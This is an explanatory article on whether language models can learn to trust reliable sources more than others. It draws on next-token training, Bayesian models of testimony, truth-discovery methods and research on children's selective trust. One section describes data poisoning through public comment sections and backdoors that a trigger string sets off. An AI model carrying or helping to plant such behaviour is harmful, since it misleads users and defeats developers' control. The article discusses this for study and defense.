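# Training Language Models to Weigh Sources the Way People Filter Testimony

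## What would it mean for a language model to trust some sources more than others?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text. It gets nearly all of its knowledge of the world from text produced by others, not all of whom are careful. Researchers who study source trust ask whether a model can learn to rely more on sources (the people, sites or publishers behind statements) that tend to be right, and whether this would better protect it against worthless or deliberately false text.

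An encyclopedia article might put a government agency's yearly budget at 11 billion dollars, while an anonymous forum post puts it at 9.5 billion. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) uses the same two figures for a fictional agency, but its lower figure appears in a piece of fan fiction. A person with no other information would believe the encyclopedia. Whether a language model does the same depends partly on how it receives the two documents.

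### Next-token training

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token training, the model receives the opening of a document and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then looks up the token that really does come next and computes a penalty, the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. It nudges the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) so as to lower the loss, and moves on. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write the objective over whole documents as

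L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)], with x drawn from p,

where p is the distribution of training text and p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to document x. The formula contains no term for whether x is true, and none for who wrote it.

Suppose both documents contain the words "the agency's annual budget is", and nothing earlier in the text reveals which document this is. If the model gives probability q to "11 billion" and 1 − q to "9.5 billion", its total loss on the two figures is −ln q − ln(1 − q). This is lowest at q = 1/2, where it is about 1.39. A model that favoured the encyclopedia's figure, with q = 0.9, would have a loss of about 2.41, and training would push it back towards an even split. If three forum pages gave the lower figure and one encyclopedia page gave the higher, the loss would be lowest at q = 1/4, because the minimum depends on how often each figure appears, not on how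 reliable its source is.

Real documents are rarely so hard to tell apart. An encyclopedia article has a different tone and layout from a forum thread, and a capable model can use those cues to predict 11 billion in one and 9.5 billion in the other, with almost no loss on either. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that predicting a forum discussion well requires simulating the people who take part in it, presumably including their mistakes. So a very good predictor could reproduce each figure in its own kind of document, and its loss on the two documents wouldn't determine which figure it gives when a user simply asks.

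In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. Krestnikov then compared the probability the models gave the correct solution with the probability they gave every wrong solution the error generator could have written. A model that merely copied the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution a share of exactly 50%. When the errors were random, models with 86 million parameters gave it 59%. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the share was 48.8%, which shows no preference for either answer (the small shortfall comes from the false solutions being slightly shorter). Models of up to about 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast, although the correct solutions did gain an advantage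 over one false rule of a different design. These are small models trained mostly on artificial mathematics, so the percentages are weak evidence about commercial systems. The more important finding is that the models favored correct answers when the errors were unpredictable, since false claims that are consistent with one another can be predictable too.

Reliability might still affect the training loss indirectly. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) notes that the content of a Wikipedia article probably helps predict a wide variety of other text more than the content of a post on the anonymous forum 4chan does. If the 11 billion figure recurs in news reports and budget documents, a model that learned it from the encyclopedia will predict those better. The loss then favours the accurate figure because other writers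 repeat it.

### Learning from a document and reading one

Developers build a language model in stages. The first, pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge by training it to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes four models that were each trained on 22 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. A further stage continued the same objective on more carefully chosen text. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. Developers then turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, selected set of examples, and often by reinforcement learning, which strengthens responses that score well.

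The prompt is everything a trained model reads when someone uses it: the user's question, any instructions, and any accompanying files or web pages. Reading a prompt does not change the model's parameters.

A model can encounter an encyclopedia article or a forum post in training or in the prompt, and "trust" means something different in training than in the prompt.

In training, the issue is how much the model takes from a document. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say that a model has "internalized" a statement to the extent that it treats the content as true when it answers related questions. A model that had internalized the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would send a tourist there to see it. Being able to repeat a statement is a much weaker sign that a model has internalized it. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) reports that even the smallest models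 tested could learn to repeat descriptions of made-up chatbots, such as one that answers in German. But after fine-tuning on 300 copies of each description, GPT-3 acted on the descriptions in at most 6% of tests, compared with 2% without fine-tuning. Replacing the copies with 300 paraphrases raised that to 17%.

Training loss is no better a guide to which sources a model trusts. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared statements from a reliable and an unreliable source, and found that the loss was essentially identical for both, even though the model internalized those from the reliable source more. A model can predict the forum post well and still answer "11 billion". This is why a model could trust some sources more than others even though it is trained to predict all of them well.

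For documents in the prompt, trust is a matter of how much credit the model gives each one. The prompt may contain both budget figures, each with its web address. Ahdritz and Kleiman found that models from mid-2025 could correctly say which sources were better but did not consistently act on that ranking. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) credits a benchmark called Learn2Discern with separating two faults: misjudging how reliable a source is, and judging it correctly but failing to use that judgement.

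Sensible trust can also be mistaken for error. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) describes an experiment in which the prompt attributed a wrong answer to a source and stated how often that source was right. Google's Gemma followed the wrong answer 1.3% of the time when the stated reliability was 20%, and 58.6% of the time when it was 90%. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 barely changed. Gemma's shift may be sensible, because a source that is right nine times in ten deserves considerable weight, even when it happens to be wrong. How much weight depends on what other evidence the model has. A fair test of trust must therefore measure whether the model's trust fits the evidence about the source, which a count of wrong answers cannot show by itself.

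### Kinds of bad data

The forum post could be wrong for several reasons, and they call for different protection.

A false figure in a post may be an honest error by someone who misremembered it or copied last year's. Text with such errors is common in training data, and base models replicate the mistakes they were trained on, which Kalai and colleagues call "garbage in, garbage out". They also show that a base model would still make errors if its sources were all accurate. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern and appear only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even when every document is accurate. Better judgement about sources can therefore only help with falsehoods that the model learned from a source.

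Junk data is text that is inaccurate or of little use, but that nobody planted to do harm. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) built one version from posts on Twitter (now X) that were shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. For a second version, they used a model to pick out superficial topics and attention-seeking style. The damage they measured was mainly to general abilities such as reasoning. Asking whether such a source is accurate misses part of the problem, because a short, popular post, such as a joke, can contain no false claims and still teach nothing.

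A poisoned document, by contrast, is one that someone deliberately places where developers are likely to collect it, so that a model trained on it acquires a belief or behaviour that person chose. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies public comment sections as a place to plant such text, because strangers can add comments to a page that somebody else owns. The aims it considers include making future models repeat particular claims, narratives or recommendations to their users, and damaging the models themselves, for instance by making them respond to certain phrases with nonsense.

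If a campaign succeeds in teaching a model the false 9.5 billion figure, the model will repeat it whenever anyone asks about the agency's budget. A backdoor, by contrast, is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as an odd string of characters, and the model otherwise acts normally. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites experiments in which behaviours planted during pretraining survived later fine-tuning, and extends the worry from what a model writes to what it does as an agent operating software on someone's behalf.

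A model that trusted the encyclopedia and the agency's own accounts more than the planted document would have grounds for resisting a false budget figure, because both contradict it. But no other documents describe how a model should respond to a meaningless string, so the model's only defense would be to distrust the planted document itself.

However, planted claims have the advantage of consistency, because a campaign can repeat one false budget figure, while honest mistakes scatter over many. Krestnikov's consistent false rule reproduces this in an experiment, and in that case ordinary training generally produced no preference for the truth.

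### Where trust can enter

A developer who wants the encyclopedia to count for more can step in at four points.

The bluntest method is to remove less trusted sources from the training data. Developers already discard most of what they collect from the web. Graf and colleagues describe filters including blocklists of web addresses, rules about length and repetition, a language check, and a classifier that scores writing quality. None of these checks whether a claim is true, so a well-written paragraph that gives the wrong budget can pass. Removing the whole forum would exclude that paragraph, but also any true information found only there.

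Giving a document less weight is less drastic than removing it. The training program multiplies each document's loss by its weight, or the developer includes some documents more often than others, which has a similar effect. In the budget example, weights of 3 for the encyclopedia and 1 for the forum would move the best value of q from 1/2 to 3/4. Removing a document is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Developers routinely make choices like this when they set the mixture of training text, though not necessarily with accuracy in mind. The K2 Team, for example, chose its mixture based on the benchmark scores it predicted.

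Labelling keeps both documents at full weight and tells the model where each one came from. A source label can be a web domain or a phrase at the top of the text. For instance, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, put "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper in front of short biographies. The label gives the model a cue for telling the two budgets apart, even when the documents are written alike. But it doesn't show which one to prefer, and the model still has to give one answer when a question has no label.

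The last possibility is that the model learns which sources to trust without being given ratings. It has to learn from the training text that one source's statements tend to fit with everything else better than another's, and then rely more on new statements from the better source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this with random strings of characters as stand-ins for sources and found a small but significant effect. They also noted the danger that popular conspiracy theories can look consistent too.

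All four methods are crude if they treat a source as equally reliable on every subject. A programmers' forum may be excellent on software faults but useless on public finance. According to *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Learn2Discern identifies this variation from claim to claim as a core limitation of giving each source a single rating.

### The comparison with testimony

Philosophers and psychologists use the word testimony for statements that someone offers as true and the receiver has not checked. Most of what people know about history, medicine or distant places comes from testimony. Almost no reader of an encyclopedia article that cites an agency's figure will audit the agency. The reader can only consider who reported the figure, whether others agree, and whether it is plausible.

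A model in pretraining is in a similar position, but with even fewer ways to check what it reads. It cannot visit the agency or call its accountants, so it can test a document only against other documents. People have had to solve a similar problem with similar clues, so it is reasonable to look to them for methods.

The comparison is loose in other respects. A child can walk away from an unreliable adult and ask somebody else, but a model's developers choose what it reads in training, and in what order. Most of those documents were also written for other readers. Someone posting on a forum was talking to other people there, perhaps in jest. Poisoned documents are an exception, because their authors write with a future model in mind. Rewriting can also hide a claim's source. The K2 Team's pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, some of it rewritten from existing documents,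 and a rewritten claim may reach the model without the style or web address that would have revealed its origin. The comparison is closer for a model that searches the web while answering a question, since it can open a second page when the first looks doubtful.

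## How much should a careful reasoner believe a source?

A reader who cannot audit an agency can still work out how much a report about it should change their mind if they know how often the source is right. Suppose a news site reports that the agency will close next year. Before seeing the report, the reader gave this a probability of 1%, which is their prior. The site is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, whether the true answer is yes or no.

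Out of 1,000 claims as unlikely as this one, 10 would be true and 990 false. The site would confirm 9 of the true ones and, by mistake, 99 of the false ones. So only 9 of its 108 confirmations would be correct, and the reader should now believe in the closure with a probability of about 8%. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer for a source of accuracy a:

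P(claim | report) = P(claim) × a / [P(claim) × a + (1 − P(claim)) × (1 − a)]

The arithmetic is easier in odds. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and the report multiplies the odds by a/(1 − a), which here is 0.9/0.1 = 9. This multiplier is the likelihood ratio, which Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, describe as a natural measure of how informative evidence is. A second independent report from an equally accurate site multiplies the odds by 9 again, giving 81 to 99, or a probability of 45%. A third would raise the probability to 88%.

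### Copies and independent reports

Two reports are independent if, given the truth, an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. If the second site copies the first, it will repeat the story whether the story is true or false. The second report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability that the story is true stays at 8%.

Often the reader can't tell whether the second site copied the first. If there is an even chance that it did, it will agree with probability 0.95 if the story is true and 0.55 if it is false. The ratio is only about 1.7, so the probability that the story is true rises to about 14%, instead of the 45% an independent report would give. Reports can also overlap without copying. Levush (2023), in *Reframing Children's Judgments of Consensus Reliability as a Process of Information Aggregation*, points out that people who agree may share a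 background, rely on the same evidence, or have discussed it before reporting. Listeners usually don't know how each person came to the belief.

### Estimating accuracy from a track record

The reader has to estimate the 90% figure, and one way is to check how often the source has been right before. A Beta distribution, which spreads belief over every possible accuracy from 0 to 100%, makes this simple. Beta(1, 1) treats all accuracies as equally likely. Each correct report adds one to the first number, and each error adds one to the second. The average accuracy is the first number divided by the sum of both.

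A source with 18 correct reports out of 20 gets Beta(19, 3), an estimated accuracy of 86%. A source with 10 correct out of 20 gets Beta(11, 11), or 50%. If the first source reports the closure, the probability that it happened rises from 1% to about 6%, while the same report from the second source leaves it at 1%. The first source's estimate is below its raw score of 90% because 20 reports is a short record. With 180 correct out of 200, the estimate would be almost 90%.

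Such estimates need not be exact. Hahn and colleagues note that a reasoner who misjudges the quality of the evidence will still converge on the truth if they have enough independent evidence and are right about whether each piece supports or counts against the claim.

Judging a source by its past accuracy is harder when nobody has found out what was true. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, call this approach outcome-based and give the example of a pregnancy test, whose manufacturer can compare its results with later births. A witness to a single crime has no such series of outcomes to check against.

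### Judging a source by what it claims

A reader who doesn't know a source's track record can still consider whether its claims are plausible. If someone asserts that the Earth is flat, a careful reasoner becomes very slightly more confident in the claim and, at the same time, much less confident that the person is reliable.

Suppose the reader thinks a news site is equally likely to be 90% accurate or to report yes or no at random. The site then reports the closure, which the reader had given a 1% chance. An accurate site would report it with probability 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.108, and a random one with probability 0.5. The probability that the site is accurate falls from 50% to 0.108/(0.108 + 0.5), or about 18%. The probability of the closure rises only to 2.3%, compared with 8% when the reader was sure of the site's accuracy. If the site had denied the closure, as the reader expected,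 the probability that it was accurate would have risen to 64%.

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a stricter model of this kind in 2003. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, set out its equations. A reliable source in this model is always right, and an unreliable one confirms the claim with a fixed probability r, usually 0.5, whatever the truth. If h is the prior probability of the claim and t the prior probability that the source is reliable, then after a confirming report

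P(reliable | report) = h × t / [h × t + (1 − t) × r].

With h = 0.01 and t = 0.5, this comes to 2%. The fall is steeper than in the news-site example because a source that never errs could confirm the claim only if it were true.

The philosopher Erik Olsson's model instead uses a distribution over how accurate a source might be, from always right to always wrong. Psychologists have built related models to describe real learners. For instance, *Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration*, by Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues, compared children's choices with a model in which an informant either knows the answer or guesses.

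### When the receiver is wrong

Judging sources by plausibility works well if the receiver's existing beliefs are roughly right, but if they are wrong, applying Bayes' rule correctly leads the receiver to distrust good sources. Suppose a reader assigns a probability of 1% to each of two unrelated claims, both of which are true. If a site correctly reports the first, the reader's estimate that the site is reliable drops from 50% to 18%, and it drops to 4.5% after the site correctly reports the second. For a site that wrongly denies both claims, the estimate rises from 50% to 76%.

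A small bias in people's own reasoning can lead them to misjudge a source's accuracy. In a model from *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024), people judge news sources by how well the reports match their own reasoning, which they wrongly assume to be free of political bias. Suppose a person's reasoning has a correlation of a with the truth and b with a political slant, and a source's reports have correlations of α and β with the same two things. The reasoning and the reports then have a correlation of aα + bβ with each other. A person who knows a but assumes that b is zero will divide this by a and estimate the source's accuracy, meaning its correlation with the truth, as α + (b/a)β.

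If a is 0.1 and b is 0.05, a source that contains only the favoured slant (α = 0, β = 1) appears to have an accuracy of 0.5, which is better than a neutral source with a real accuracy of 0.4. The person's small bias has a large effect because the model divides it by the strength of their reasoning, which is also low. This example uses the simplest version of the model, in which people do not observe which position each political side favours. Gentzkow and colleagues also found that reading every available source, instead of choosing one, may leave the distortion unchanged or increase it.

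Judging a source by the plausibility of its reports also performs poorly in simulations. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) compared this method with other ways of estimating the quality of evidence, and Merdes and colleagues extended the comparison to the Bovens–Hartmann model. Each simulated reasoner began undecided about a claim, with about 67% trust in its source, and received ten reports. Reasoners that revised their trust after each report ended with beliefs roughly as accurate as those of reasoners that kept it fixed. Knowing at the start how often such claims are true improved their estimates of the source, but large errors in belief remained.

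Hahn and colleagues then placed up to 100 simulated reasoners in a network where they could share their conclusions. They counted a group as polarised if at least one member ended more than 99.9% sure of the claim and another was equally sure it was false. Without communication, groups with fixed trust never polarised in the main simulations, but some groups that revised their trust did. Communication made polarisation more common in both kinds of group. Polarisation arose even though the reasoners had no motive except accuracy, and von Sydow and colleagues traced part of it to those that came to regard opposing reporters as reliably wrong and so took each contrary report as support for their own view.

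### Sources worse than chance, and liars

Anyone who knows that a source is reliably wrong can still learn from it. If a site is right only 10% of the time on yes-or-no questions, its report that a claim is true should lower a reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to 10%. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, give the example of a used-car dealer whose praise for one of two cars is a reason to prefer the other.

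Whether a given accuracy is worse than chance depends on the number of possible answers. On a question with four options, a source that is right 40% of the time, and otherwise picks evenly among the wrong answers, doubles the odds of the answer it names. With two options, 40% accuracy would lower those odds. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, state that with four options, a report from a source with 25% accuracy should have no effect, and a report from a less accurate source should count against the answer it names. The language models they tested did not meet this standard.

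The Bovens–Hartmann model cannot represent a source that lies consistently, because the least reliable source it allows is one that answers at random. Olsson's model can, yet Merdes and colleagues found that a reasoner using it with no background knowledge did not learn that such a source was lying. In one example, the reasoner starts undecided about a claim, and its trust in the source follows a Beta(2, 1) distribution, which has a mean of 67%. After the source makes the same false claim three times, the reasoner's belief in the claim has risen to 67%, then 80%, then 90%. Its trust in the source has also risen, to 75%, because the second and third reports agree with a belief that the earlier reports created.

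Part of that rise comes from the shortcut of updating after each report and then forgetting the earlier ones, which ignores the link that has formed between belief in the claim and trust in the source. An exact calculation on all three reports together gives 80% for the claim and 73% for the source, so the liar still gains both belief and trust.

A strategic liar is more dangerous than a consistent one. The Beta calculation assumes that a source will be as accurate on the next claim as it was on earlier ones, but a liar can tell the truth whenever someone might check and lie only when it benefits from doing so. After 200 correct reports out of 200, the source's estimated accuracy is 99.5%, and its word would raise the probability of a claim from 1% to 67%, even if that claim is the lie.

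Now suppose the reader allows a 5% chance that the source would assert this particular claim whether or not it was true, while being as accurate as an honest source about everything else. The source's track record cannot reduce that 5%, because an honest source would have the same record. The report now raises the probability of the claim to only about 15%, and no number of past true statements could raise it above 17%. To judge the claim better, the reader needs evidence about what the source stands to gain from it, or a report from someone with different interests.

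### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

With many sources and many questions, a program can simultaneously estimate which sources are accurate and which answers are true. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating clinicians' error rates when nobody knows the patients' true conditions. It estimates how often each clinician puts a patient who belongs in one category into another, so it can allow for a doctor whose ratings are consistently too severe. Computer scientists later developed related methods, called truth discovery, for databases and websites that conflict.

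The simplest version gives each source a single accuracy. Suppose three websites answer seven yes-or-no questions. The program first assumes that each site is 80% accurate, so every vote multiplies the odds of its answer by 4. If two sites answer yes and one answers no, the odds of yes are 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 4, or 80%. The program then re-estimates each site's accuracy as the average probability of its seven answers, and repeats both steps with the new accuracies.

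| Questions | A | B | C | P(yes), round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | yes | no | yes | 80% | 77% | 77% |
| 3 and 4 | yes | yes | no | 80% | 77% | 77% |
| 5 and 6 | yes | yes | yes | 98% | 94% | 91% |
| 7 | yes | no | no | 20% | 42% | 52% |

After the first round, A's estimated accuracy is 77%, and B's and C's are both 68%. After the second, B's and C's have fallen to 64%. In the third round, A narrowly outvotes B and C on question 7, because each of them has often been the only source to disagree on other questions.

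The table doesn't prove that A is right. The data would fit equally well if every true answer were reversed and each site were wrong as often as this calculation estimates it is right. Only the starting guess of 80% rules that out. The program can also produce overconfident estimates from so little data. If it keeps running, A's estimated accuracy approaches 100%.

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) applied the idea to the web at Google. Sixteen programs had extracted 2.8 billion simple facts, such as a person's nationality, from web pages. Because the programs made far more errors than the pages did, the method estimates the reliability of both. Otherwise, a program's misreading would count as an error on the page.

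In one of their examples, four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American and two give it as Kenyan. Each page is 60% accurate, and there are ten possible wrong answers. Each page multiplies the odds of its answer by 10 × 0.6/0.4 = 15, which makes "American" 99.5% probable. With only one possible wrong answer, the same pages would make it 69% probable. Agreement counts for so much here because independent mistakes tend to scatter across the wrong answers, whereas copying repeats the same mistake. If three more pages copied "Kenyan" and the program took them to be independent, it would make the false answer 94% probable.

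The system produced usable accuracy scores for about 119 million pages. These scores differed sharply from popularity. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, Google's link-based measure of popularity, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. Dong and colleagues also checked 100 sites with high accuracy scores by hand and judged 85 trustworthy.

When the researchers set the initial accuracies using Freebase, a database of facts, the average squared error of the method's truth estimates fell from 0.105 to 0.054. Freebase also supplied many of the test answers, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit. Methods for detecting copying between sources existed, but Dong and colleagues could not yet apply them to billions of web sources.

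## How do young children decide whom to believe?

Young children can check some of what adults tell them because they already know the names of everyday things. If an adult calls a ball a cookie, the child knows this is wrong and can be more careful when the same adult names something unfamiliar. Google's method for rating websites worked similarly when it started from a database of known facts.

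In 1930 the psychologist Jean Piaget suggested that children become sceptical of what others tell them only fairly late. But experiments since 2004 have found that children show selective trust at age 3, and in some studies at age 2, meaning that they believe some informants (the people who give them testimony) more than others.

### Counting mistakes

In the standard experiment, a child watches, usually on video, as two adults name familiar objects. One names them correctly, while the other calls a brush a plate and a doll a cup. The adults then give different made-up names to an object the child has no word for, such as a sprinkler head, and the researcher asks the child which name is right. In many versions, the researcher also asks which adult the child would like to consult and which one was better at answering.

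In *Trust in Testimony* (2004), Koenig, Clément and Harris presented 3- and 4-year-olds with one accurate and one inaccurate informant. Children who could consistently say which informant had been right or wrong later trusted the accurate one about new words, while the others trusted both indiscriminately. In a 2005 follow-up by Koenig and Harris, only the 4-year-olds reliably preferred the accurate informant to the inaccurate one. The 3-year-olds preferred the accurate informant when the alternative was an adult who admitted not knowing the objects' names.

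Most people are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007) varied how many of four familiar objects each informant named correctly in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*. They tested 41 children in one experiment and 57 in another, and excluded a few who accepted an obviously wrong name. The table gives the share of trials on which children accepted the more accurate informant's name for a new object, where guessing would give 50%. The last column applies the Beta calculation to the informants' naming records, to show how much more reliable a careful reasoner would judge one informant to be than the other.

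| Correct answers out of four | 3-year-olds | 4-year-olds | Gap in estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 against 0 | 67% | 88% | 67 points |
| 4 against 1 | 68% | 80% | 50 points |
| 3 against 0 (first experiment) | 50% | 80% | 50 points |
| 3 against 0 (second experiment) | 55% | 69% | 50 points |
| 3 against 1 | 51% | 62% | 33 points |

Four-year-olds did better than chance in every condition, though their preference was weakest when the informants differed least in accuracy. Three-year-olds did better than chance only when one informant had made no mistakes. A careful reasoner would find 4 correct answers against 1 as informative as 3 against 0, but the 3-year-olds used only the first record. Pasquini and colleagues concluded that 3-year-olds stop trusting anyone who makes a single error, while 4-year-olds keep some kind of count. When asked which of two imperfect informants was "not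 very good" at answering, some children replied that both were not very good.

The experiment does not show whether 4-year-olds count errors or work out the proportion of answers that are wrong, because every informant gave four answers. Pasquini and colleagues suggested comparing someone who makes four errors in eight answers with someone who makes four in four. A child who counted only errors would trust these two equally, and would eventually distrust whoever talked the most.

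In *Preschoolers Continually Adjust Their Epistemic Trust Based on an Informant's Ongoing Accuracy*, 120 children aged 4 to 7 played a game with four rounds. In each round, an informant looked into two cups and said which one held a sticker. The child guessed, and then saw where the sticker was. The informant was wrong once, in the first, second or third round. Children kept adjusting their trust to how accurate she had been so far, and their ideas about her intentions or character did not explain the pattern.

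Trust built this way can last. Pasquini and colleagues describe a further study in which 3- and 4-year-olds favoured the accurate informant almost as strongly after a week as they had at first.

### How strong is the preference?

Many of these studies have only about 20 children in each age group, so pooled results are a better guide to the size of the effect. *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2020) pooled 51 studies of children aged 3 to 6 in three meta-analyses. Children favoured more knowledgeable informants and those with attractive social traits, each by a medium-to-large margin, even though many such social traits have nothing to do with knowledge.

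An earlier Chinese-language review, *Children's Selective Trust* (Tong, Wang and Li, 2019), reports how strongly an informant's past accuracy affects children's trust. For accepting the accurate informant's answer, the median effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.61 at age 3 and 0.96 at age 4. Cohen's d here measures how far children's choices lie from chance, in standard deviations; researchers usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

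*How Children Learn From Others* (Sobel and Finiasz, 2020) reviewed 63 papers on word learning with 6,525 participants, mostly aged 2 to 5. When informants differed only in accuracy or expertise, children gave the appropriate answer about 67% of the time when asked what a new object was called. Guessing gives 50% in the usual test with two informants. Children are therefore more likely to learn from the better informant, but they still often learn from the worse one.

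Tong, Wang and Danovitch found that 4-year-olds were more likely than 3-year-olds to accept a knowledgeable informant's answer. Sobel and Finiasz found no relation between age and acceptance, although older children were better at choosing whom to ask and at saying who had been more accurate. The results probably differ partly because Tong and colleagues included only studies with two informants. In Sobel and Finiasz's larger set of studies, the youngest children did better with one informant than with two, but this difference had disappeared by age 4. Some of the apparent growth in selective trust may therefore come from children getting better at handling two people who contradict each other.

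Children may rely on someone they know is unreliable when they have nobody better to believe. Sobel and Finiasz cite experiments by Vanderbilt, Heyman and Liu (2014) in which children who had met only one informant relied on her even after she had been inaccurate.

### When the better informant is less likeable

A child may have to choose between someone who knows more and someone who is nicer. In the third meta-analysis by Tong and colleagues, 3-year-olds showed no preference for a knowledgeable informant with negative social traits over a less knowledgeable one with positive traits, while children aged 4 to 6 consistently preferred the more knowledgeable informant.

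Other summaries make this look less certain. In the Chinese-language review by Tong and colleagues, the median effect of accuracy was slightly negative (−0.17) when a social trait favored the less accurate informant. Sobel and Finiasz found that children accepted the more competent informant's answer 55% of the time when the cues conflicted and 77% when they agreed.

Whether accuracy outweighs an informant's other traits seems to depend on the trait. Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Choosing your informant*, found that children aged 3 to 5 at first preferred a familiar teacher to an unfamiliar one, and later work reports that errors by the preferred person can reverse such a preference. Accuracy also outweighed a native accent among 4- and 5-year-olds. But *Selective Trust in Preschoolers*, a systematic review of 45 studies, describes an experiment by Bascandziev and Harris (2016) in which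 4- and 5-year-olds preferred an attractive informant to a less attractive one who had made fewer mistakes. In *Epistemic or interpersonal*, which tested 134 children aged 5 to 7, the 5-year-olds were less willing to learn from an unpleasant informant, while the 7-year-olds took more account of whether the task called for knowledge or kindness.

Young children may trust people more readily than machines simply because they are human. *Living in a digital ecology* reports that 3- and 4-year-olds based their trust in robots and voice assistants on past accuracy, but generally trusted humans even after the humans had been wrong.

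### Following the majority

Children who cannot check a claim themselves can see whether other people agree with it. Corriveau, Fusaro and Harris (2009), in *Going With the Flow*, showed 3- and 4-year-olds a film of four women with three unfamiliar objects. When a voice asked for "the modi", three of the women pointed to one object and the fourth pointed to another. Over four such trials, the 3-year-olds chose the majority's object 2.7 times on average and the 4-year-olds 2.8 times. Random choice among the three objects would give an average of 1.3.

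Two of the majority then left, and the remaining woman and the dissenter gave different names for new objects. Both age groups still tended to favour the woman from the majority, but less strongly. They accepted her name about 2.4 times out of four, where chance was 2. The children had seen no evidence that she was right about anything, but they treated her earlier agreement with others as if it were a good track record.

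Siding with the majority can be sensible. Three people guessing independently among three objects would all pick the same one only once in nine tries, so their agreement suggests that they know something. A second experiment ruled out the possibility that children simply looked where most hands were pointing. Two women each pointed at one object with one hand, while a third woman pointed at another with both hands, and the children still sided with the two.

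A harder question is whether children notice what a consensus is based on. In *Learning from multiple informants* (Kim and Spelke, 2020), 4-year-olds watched cartoon characters report what was in a closed box. A character with two friends looked inside and whispered to them, and then all three named the same object. A character without friends also looked inside but named a different object. The children tended to side with the group, even though only one of its members had looked inside. They showed no such preference when the character with friends gave the same report three times and the friends stayed silent.

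If the friends would repeat anything they heard, their agreement adds no more evidence than a copied news report, and there is still only one observation on each side. Kim and Spelke suggest that the friends' agreement may instead be evidence that the first character observes well and reports honestly. That would make it reasonable to follow the group, but the experiment doesn't show that the children reasoned this way.

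Kim and Spelke then had the character with friends announce, without looking into the box, that she would pretend to know what was inside and tell her friends. All three again gave the same answer, but the children now sided with the lone character, who had looked. So by age 4 children can reject a majority when it is clear to them that none of its members know the answer. Each condition had only 16 children, who answered two questions each, and the advantage of agreement over repetition in the first experiment was only just significant.

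Children find it harder to discount a majority with a poor track record. In *Four- to Six-Year-Old Children's Sensitivity to Reliability Versus Consensus*, Bernard, Proust and Clément (2015) had children in Lyon watch three informants agree on which unfamiliar object a new word meant, while a fourth disagreed. The three then misnamed four familiar objects, such as calling a cup a sponge, while the dissenter named them all correctly. Every child also named these objects correctly. Yet when the informants returned to unfamiliar objects, with three to choose from and chance at 33%, the 4-year-olds still followed the unreliable group on 50% of trials, the 5-year-olds on 66% and the 6-year-olds on 72%.

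Bernard and colleagues concluded from this experiment and a second one that 4- and 5-year-olds favour an unreliable group over a reliable dissenter, while 6-year-olds favour the dissenter. Only the 6-year-olds in the second experiment did so, however, so the change at that age may depend on the procedure. At 4 and 5, children can still side with a group because it is larger, even after seeing it make four obvious mistakes.

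### Surprising claims

Children also judge testimony by whether it fits what they already believe. In 2004 experiments by Vikram Jaswal, described by Corriveau and Harris (2010), an adult gave something a category name that didn't match its appearance. Three-year-olds often accepted the unexpected name and drew further conclusions from it. Four-year-olds generally deferred as much only if the adult showed that the name was intentional, by saying something like "You're not going to believe this, but this is actually a bird." The warning makes a careless mistake less likely, though it doesn't make the claim itself more plausible.

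Children are similarly cautious when a group contradicts what they can see. When three adults agreed on a wrong answer about which of several lines was the longest, 3- and 4-year-olds usually kept to their own judgement but sometimes went along with the adults. In a related experiment with different children, 4-year-olds went along with an obvious error in 37% of cases. Kim and Spelke note that children conform less when they answer in private, so some of this agreement is probably politeness rather than belief.

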